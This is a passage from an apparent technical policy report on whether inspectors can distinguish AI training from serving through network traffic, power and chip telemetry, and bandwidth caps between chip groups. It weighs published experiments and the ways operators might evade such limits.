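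Each group in Google's design is also a smaller data-parallel job, whose replicas exchange gradients with each other at every step. The table compares the layouts for the 70-billion-weight model. All the figures are calculations, and the two rows with eight groups assume that the 256 chips in each group split the work of sending one copy of the weights.

| Layout | Sent between groups, per chip | Timing between groups | Gradient traffic inside a group, per chip |
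|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 64 replicas | 4.2 GB/s | Every 2.05 seconds | Not applicable |
| DiLoCo, 64 groups of one replica, every 500 steps | 8 MB/s | Every 17 minutes | None |
| DiLoCo, eight groups of eight replicas, every 500 steps | 0.9 MB/s | Every 17 minutes | 3.7 GB/s |
| Fragments as in Google's tests, eight groups | 11 MB/s each way | Every 2.05 seconds | 3.7 GB/s |

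The instrument's location matters more here than its sensitivity. With eight large groups, an inspector who measures between the servers of one group will find traffic much like that of any other training run, but one who measures on the links between groups will find very little.

### What rare communication costs

The number of groups and how often they communicate depend partly on how much model quality the developer will give up. Google's results suggest that frequent exchange among a few groups barely reduces quality. With eight groups, a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary data parallelism, and 58.8 on image tests, against 58.7. The two methods also matched at 9 billion weights, the largest model in the comparison.

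Longer gaps seem to reduce model quality more. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) includes tests of standard DiLoCo on a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained by eight workers on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 18.65 when the workers combined every 100 steps, 22.67 at every 500 and 28.17 at every 1,000. The 17-minute interval in the example therefore falls in a range where a small model lost a good deal of quality. The run was short, and a larger model might lose less.

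Using more groups also makes the trained model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 workers on a model with 178 million weights, combining their changes every 30 steps. All the low-communication methods fell further behind ordinary data parallelism as the number of workers grew. A better way of merging the changes helped, but with a billion weights and eight workers it improved the loss by only 1.2%. A developer with 2,048 chips therefore has a reason to prefer eight large groups to 64 small ones, and the chips within each large group still exchange gradients in the ordinary way.

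The largest of these runs, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), is close in size to the example. Participants trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. They combined their changes to the weights infrequently and compressed them heavily. The developers found the model broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. This is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, but it shows that the method works well beyond laboratory scale.

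Developers have reasons to adopt low-communication training even on a fast network. When one chip fails in ordinary data-parallel training, every replica has to wait. In a Google simulation of failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, eight loosely connected groups kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed machines. If that advantage holds on real hardware, low-communication training would become common for the largest runs, and no one could infer an operator's motives from rare exchanges between groups.

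### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Many developers adapt a finished model without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by training a pair of narrow matrices, called an adapter, beside each large weight matrix. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-16 adapter consists of an 8,192 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 8,192 matrix. Together they have about 262,000 weights, compared with 67 million in the original.

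Rank-16 adapters on every large matrix in the 70-billion-weight model would have about 207 million weights, or 0.3% of the total. Only these weights need gradients. If the developer used the same 2,048 chips, each chip would send about 25 megabytes per step instead of 8.6 gigabytes. Each step would also be about a third shorter because the chips would no longer compute gradients for the frozen weights. Each chip would therefore send an average of about 19 megabytes per second.

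Few developers would use so many chips, because the whole job can fit in one server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The frozen weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the adapters with their gradients and optimizer data add only a few more, although long texts need extra space for activations. When the job runs on one server, no gradients leave it.

If the job does span several servers as a pipeline, it still produces the two-way traffic described earlier, because gradients must pass backwards through the frozen layers to reach the adapters.

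Whether this gap matters depends on the rule. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^19 operations, several hundred thousand times less than the EU's threshold. A regulator looking for large runs can ignore a run this small, but one enforcing a ban on all further training of a certain model could not rely on network records.

### Training inside one rack

A full training run can also be invisible from the outer network if it fits within one rack. A rack of 72 GPUs has room for two 32-chip replicas of the 70-billion-weight model, and the outer network would carry only their training data and checkpoints.

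One rack can do only a limited amount of computing. Even if each GPU sustained 10^15 operations per second, two and a half times the rate in the training example, a 72-GPU rack would need about 4.4 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Single racks therefore matter little under that threshold today. Nvidia's planned 576-GPU racks could change that, since they would need about 200 days at the same rate per GPU.

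Racks can also work together through low-communication training. If 32 racks each held two replicas and synchronized every 500 steps, each rack would send about 271 gigabytes every 17 minutes, or 4 megabytes per second per chip. Gradient traffic from individual steps would all stay on NVLink. Of the arrangements described here, this one puts the least traffic on the network for a run of more than 2,000 chips, although the loss of quality may start to matter with 32 separate groups.

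### Are training and serving becoming the same job?

The workloads above support a broader argument that training and serving are converging and that a test to separate them will become less useful over time. There is good evidence for part of this argument. The developer of the Laguna models uses one program for customer requests, internal use and generation for reinforcement learning.

The text being processed can also be similar. In the Beam run, more than 94% of the generating chips' input was already in the cache, close to the 95% that *ISER-MoE* measured for requests from coding agents. An inspector looking at one generating server would have little chance of telling whether it was being used for a customer or a training run.

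Training and serving traffic have also become more alike. Expert-parallel serving synchronizes hundreds of chips, as training does, while Google's decoupled groups train without waiting for one another. Tight synchronization across many servers is therefore now a poor sign of training, though it was once a fairly good one.

But serving can continue indefinitely with the same weights, while training has to send information about weight changes to every copy of the model that learns from them. Developers can make that information smaller, send it less often or keep it inside a rack, but they can't remove it and still train one model across many racks. For the 70-billion-weight model, even the compressed updates in reinforcement learning are more than a gigabyte each.

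The convergence argument is therefore stronger for individual chips than for whole clusters. It also means that when a group of chips looks like a service, an inspector needs to know where its weights come from and how often they change, as well as whether it answers users. A company that trained on its customers' conversations while serving them would pass the test of whether traffic follows demand, because its generating chips would be serving users and contributing to training at the same time.

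### Evidence from power and chip counters

When gradients never reach the network, an inspector can look at the chips' power use or at readings from the chips. Three 2026 studies report high accuracy, each at a different scale.

Kimpson and colleagues ran a test on simulated building power that detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The test needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second, and it covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The 2.05-second step in the training example falls inside that range, but the 30-second steps typical of Alibaba's platform do not. The simulated runs also used 90% of the AI chips' peak power. A single rack in a large building would account for a far smaller share, so the meter would have to be on the rack. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Kimpson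 and colleagues have now supplied one for simulated buildings, but nobody has supplied one for a real building.

Measurements on a single chip are better suited to small jobs. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of training, inference and unrelated computing, and their classifier sorted these into the three classes with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because memory speed limits it and the chip draws less power during it. The traces included adapter fine-tuning on all 17 language models, a job that may send no gradients over the network.

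*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power, temperature and memory use, read once per second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. No run used more than eight GPUs in a server. The method needs no new equipment, but an operator could falsify the readings, as they could with network-card counters.

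These accuracy figures are not comparable because one study used simulated buildings and the other two used short runs on real chips. Every method would also produce many false positives where training is rare. Operators can disguise training, which lowers the accuracy of all three methods by uncertain amounts.

Reinforcement learning remains difficult for all of them. None of the three studies lists it as a separate workload. If the same chips generate for 75 seconds and train for 21, a five-second trace would fall in the generating phase almost four times out of five, so an inspector would have to record for several minutes. If separate chips do the two jobs, a perfect chip-level classifier would correctly label 82% of the chips in the Beam run as inference. The inspector would still need the record of weight transfers between the 8,576 generating chips and the 1,920 training chips to connect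 the two groups.

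## Capping bandwidth between groups of chips instead of classifying traffic

An inspector can avoid classifying traffic by making large training runs too slow to be worthwhile. The operator divides its chips into groups, keeps the fast links inside each group, and accepts a low limit on traffic between groups. Requests and answers fit under the limit, but a full set of gradients would take hours or days to send. The inspector then needs no step timings or false-alarm rates. However, the operator has to fit every serving deployment inside one group and give up any legitimate work that needs more bandwidth than the limit allows.

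### From fixed sets to adjustable limits

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, and each chip makes fast connections only to the others in its pod. A chip stops working if it detects altered firmware or an extra chip. The paper also describes an alternative in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of connections allowed. Chips in large clusters fail often, and a fixed set makes them difficult to replace. The paper lists as an open question how to allow replacements without also allowing extra chips.

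Both versions need new chips. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit into the networking equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use. They imagine a device at the edge of each group with a physical switch that allows either about 400 gigabits per second or about 1 megabit per second. Cameras and visiting inspectors could check its position. They derive the lower setting from the 128-chip groups described earlier, each holding one replica of Llama 3.1 405B:

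1. Ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
2. Low-communication training might make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, which would reduce this to 13.1 megabytes per second.
3. A cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit) would slow even that run about 100 times. It is still above the 85 kilobytes per second that the group needs for prompts.

The assumption about smaller exchanges is based on a method that compressed gradients by a factor of 117 during fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment rough, but later evidence supports it fairly well. The *Covenant-72B* run compressed its updates by a factor of about 146, relative to 32-bit numbers, while training a model from scratch.

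An operator could also try to make each group a stage in one long pipeline, since activations are smaller than gradients. Under the same cap, a deliberately narrow model with 5,000 two-byte values per token could pass only 12.5 tokens per second from group to group. Compressing the activations by a factor of 100 would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the original Llama run.

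### The experiment on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on real hardware in July 2026, using two servers with two A100s each, joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds, and they averaged many of the readings over five minutes.

| Job | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-weight Mixtral | 1 to 3 GB/s |
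| DiLoCo, combining every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Text serving | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation, five-second clips | Wan2.2 | Under 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

They use these results to propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers, plus an alert when a server sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. An operator could time its bursts to fall between slow readings. The hourly alert covers this weakness, which a hard limit does not have.

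The image and video tests address Scher and Thiergart's concern that a cap might rule out everything except text. Video fit easily under the cap because each clip takes so long to generate. Images came closer to the limit. The test handled one image request every two seconds, and if traffic grows in proportion to the request rate, one request per second would exceed the cap.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not run DiLoCo with the limit enforced, but its effect can be estimated from their totals. Without the limit, sending 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 83 minutes. With the limit of 1 megabyte per second, it would take 116 days, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. On these servers, the limit would make ordinary training about 2,000 times slower,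 and DiLoCo would be about 20 times slower than ordinary training without the limit.

Their version of DiLoCo was also simple, sending its changes uncompressed and in bursts. An operator trying to avoid notice would compress the changes and spread them evenly over time.

### A model that spans both servers

The experiment's gap between training and serving depends on the text model, Llama 2 70B, fitting inside one server. Because it did, traffic between the chips in a replica never crossed the measured link.

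Suppose they had split the same model over all four GPUs. It has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, so the earlier formula gives 161 all-reduces of 16 kilobytes for each token. In a ring of four chips, each server would send the other about 4 megabytes per token. The text test handled one request every two seconds, with answers of about 500 words, or roughly 325 tokens per second in total. With tensor parallelism, each server would have sent about 1.3 gigabytes per second, as much as in training. With a two-stage pipeline, the first server would have sent at least 5 megabytes per second, five times the proposed limit. (These are calculations, and they leave out the prompts, which would add more.)

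The experiment therefore does not show that serving in general stays under 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services often run across many servers and that their tests left out optimisations such as key-value caching.

They also estimate the gap for a large model, DeepSeek-R1, with a rack of 72 GPUs as the group:

- **Training:** 671 billion gradients at two bytes each come to 1.34 terabytes, which a rack sends and receives once per step. With ten-second steps, that is 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second in both directions together, which they round to 10^11.
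- **Serving:** 72 GPUs handling 10,000 tokens per second each, at two bytes per token, need 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second, which they round to 10^6.

The gap is a factor of about 100,000. But the serving figure of 1.4 megabytes per second is already above the experiment's 1-megabyte limit, and about 11 times the cap Scher and Thiergart suggested for a larger group in 2024. They used serving speeds of about 300 tokens per second per GPU. Any fixed cap will need raising as serving gets faster.

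Two bytes per token is also achievable only with very little packet overhead. The same rack would need 180 megabytes per second at the 250 bytes per token used earlier for outside links. An operator under a tight cap would have to put several tokens in each packet instead of streaming each one to the user separately.

### How large a group should be

A group must be large enough to hold a complete deployment, including both prefill and decode. If the inspector capped each 72-GPU rack, an operator could not keep serving DeepSeek-V3 on 320 chips, because the expert traffic between racks would far exceed any cap low enough to hinder training. The operator would have to enlarge the group or switch to one of the newer layouts that fit in a single rack.

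The group also has to be too small to complete a forbidden training run alone. At 400 teraflop/s per chip, a group of 128 would take about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. About 320 newer chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would reach it in one year. A group large enough for the widest published DeepSeek-V3 deployment is about that size, so it could be a concern if it used new chips. A threshold of 10^26 operations would allow groups ten times as large. Google's pods of more than 9,000 chips are too large under either threshold, so an inspector would have to restrict the links inside them.

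These two requirements suggest basing the size of each group on the model the operator declares. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design not yet built, does this by giving each group only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model. Training takes several times as much memory as serving, so a much larger model could not be trained inside one group. For a permitted model of six trillion weights, the group would be a 72-GPU rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory on its chips. Training a model ten times larger would take at least 480 terabytes, the memory of about 36 racks.

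The training chips would then have to exchange activations between racks for every token, and DiLoCo does not reduce this traffic. The design makes the exchange harder by using a router that sends each incoming request to a random rack out of at least 100. A rack working on one part of the model could not control which rack received its activations, so most would go to racks that could not use them.

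Lucid Computing used an AI research tool to estimate that such a run would need at least 350 times the normal computing time. Much of the delay comes from the router. The cap alone would slow the run by a factor of about 90 to 220, or about 25 if the operator could compress activations heavily. An operator could reach those lower figures by putting only racks that hold the same part of the model behind each router, so Lucid Computing wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

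### How low the cap should be

Published proposals set very different caps. Lucid Computing would allow each rack 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, averaged over a minute. That is 1,000 times what Scher and Thiergart suggested for a group nearly twice as large. Lucid Computing based its figure on the busiest legitimate load it could model. A rack processing 450,000 input tokens of text per second would receive 5 to 6 megabytes per second, and one processing mostly images could receive 30 to 60.

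A cap this high does little against training runs whose replicas each fit inside one rack. In the 70-billion-weight training example, 32 racks each hold two replicas, and the replicas combine their changes every 500 steps, or about every 17 minutes. If a central server outside the cap averages the changes, as Scher and Thiergart assume, each rack sends and receives 140 gigabytes per exchange, or 1.4 gigabytes with 100-fold compression.

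| Cap per rack | Time for 140 GB | Slowdown | Time for 1.4 GB | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB/s | 13 days | 1,090 times | 3.1 hours | 11 times |
| 1 MB/s | 39 hours | 137 times | 23 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 125 MB/s | 19 minutes | 1.1 times | 11 seconds | None |

These calculated figures favour the operator, because they assume that the racks keep training while they exchange data and they leave out any loss of quality from combining so rarely. Even the strictest cap slows the compressed run by a factor of only 11, compared with the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart aimed for. Their group of chips does about twice as much computing as one of these racks, and they assumed 100 steps between exchanges instead of 500.

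Any dense model that a single rack can train, up to roughly a trillion weights, would fare about the same, because a larger model has more to send but also takes longer over each step. Lucid Computing says its design does not target models that fit in one rack, but that the cap and router would still keep such runs from spreading efficiently across many racks. The last row of the table suggests that these runs could still do so. Random routing would do little to stop them either, because every rack needs the same averaged changes, so a delivery to any rack is useful.

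An operator could avoid the delay by taking more training steps between exchanges. The cap would then lower model quality instead of slowing training, but there is little evidence on how much quality would be lost beyond a few hundred steps and a few dozen groups. An inspector who wants a cap to work against low-communication training therefore needs one only slightly above the bandwidth that text serving uses.

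Another option is to erase the groups' memory regularly and reload only approved weights. A group training in secret would lose its progress and have to fetch it again through the cap. Nearly all the weights would have changed during training, so the download could approach 140 gigabytes and take 39 hours at 1 megabyte per second. Daily wipes could interrupt the download before it finished, so the run would barely advance.

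Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a provable wipe of an Nvidia GB200 system takes about 24 hours, almost all of it spent wiping slow disks. Without the disks, a wipe would take about 43 minutes for each compute tray, one of the servers in the rack. If an operator kept the disks outside the groups and wiped all the trays at once, a daily wipe would take up about 3% of the chips' time, plus the time to reload the model.

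### Loading models and moving caches

A bandwidth cap low enough to keep groups from exchanging gradients also makes loading model weights into a group impractically slow. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 kilobytes per second would take about 75 days. They suggest letting the operator switch a group to full speed for a short time every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list three possible solutions: a similar exception for infrequent bursts, a limit on total traffic over a longer period, and a server, trusted by the inspector, that would check the weights before passing them into the group.

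Full-speed loading also lets an operator exchange training updates between groups, though this helps ordinary training little. In 48 hours the 70-billion-weight example completes about 84,000 steps, and a small model lost much of its quality with only 1,000 steps between exchanges. The inspector can restrict such exchanges further by lifting the limit only for data entering the group.

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop, because the generating chips only have to receive new weights and send out text, which a loading exception allows. Operators may not need the exception. In the earlier 70-billion-weight example, sending only the changed weights takes 2.5 gigabytes per update, or 25 megabytes per second at one update every 100 seconds. This fits easily under Lucid Computing's cap, but under a cap of 1 megabyte per second each update would take 42 minutes. The cap would still limit the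 512 chips that compute the gradients if they were spread over several racks. However, an operator could put those chips in a cluster that the inspector does not know about and use the capped racks, which hold three-quarters of the chips, for generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and adapter training among the method's weaknesses and leave the analysis to later work.

Limiting key-value cache transfers would affect ordinary customers more. A 2,000-token prompt for the 70-billion-weight model produces a 655-megabyte cache, which would take 11 minutes to transfer under a cap of 1 megabyte per second and 5 seconds under Lucid Computing's. An operator could not put prefill in one group and decode in another unless it used a model with a very small cache. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cache for the same prompt is about 1.8 megabytes, the operator could send one cache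 every two seconds under the lower cap.

Groups also could not share a pool of stored caches. A returning user would have to go back to the same group, or the new group would have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid Computing's router assigns requests at random, so reprocessing would be normal. In the *ISER-MoE* tests with coding agents, about 95% of the cache came from earlier requests, so losing all of it would mean processing about 20 times as many tokens. Lucid Computing allows for this extra processing when it sets the cap, and says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research. For services that mainly run agents, the extra processing could be the design's largest drawback.

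Lucid Computing would also turn each group of chips into a "pure inference appliance". To search the web or run code, an AI agent would have to send its request to a program outside the group and receive the result as a new prompt. The company thinks developers could adapt ordinary text services without much trouble, but research and interactive debugging would suffer.

### Who has to trust the limiter

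An inspector who relies on software like Sarbakysh and Moskvin's has to trust that it covers every link between the groups and that the operator has not altered its readings. Their monitor covered the main Ethernet card and the internal bus but not the management network. They suggest using security hardware that can verify the software, though this would not reveal an undeclared cable.

A separate device at the boundary is more convincing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth at each compute tray using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The prototype shows that a hardware limiter is feasible, while the two-server experiment tested whether a limit would separate the workloads. Nobody has yet run training and serving through an enforced limit on a production-sized cluster.

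A limiter only has to count bytes and hold some of them back. Unlike the taps that Cankaya describes, it keeps no copy of the data, so an operator can encrypt all of it. This simplicity also makes it easier for rival states to agree on the equipment. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own limiter and install the two in series. The lower of the two limits would then apply, so the inspecting side would not need to trust the operator's device. The operator would still want assurance that the inspector's device was not leaking information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies a similar principle to network taps, using small security-critical devices that one side secures for itself instead of chips that both sides must trust.

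Neither limiter helps if data can go around it. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could be enough for distributed training. That is 500 times their cap, so they suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator might need to compromise only a few devices, which could then carry averaged gradients between groups. Inspectors would have to check every boundary, because one unrestricted path could serve many groups.

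Physical limits on existing equipment are also easy to remove. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage because governments could relax the rules if large training runs became safe. But a government that left the agreement could also restore the fast links by changing the networking equipment, and so regain a training cluster. A fixed set built into the chips would be much harder to undo, but it would require waiting for new chips to replace the old ones.
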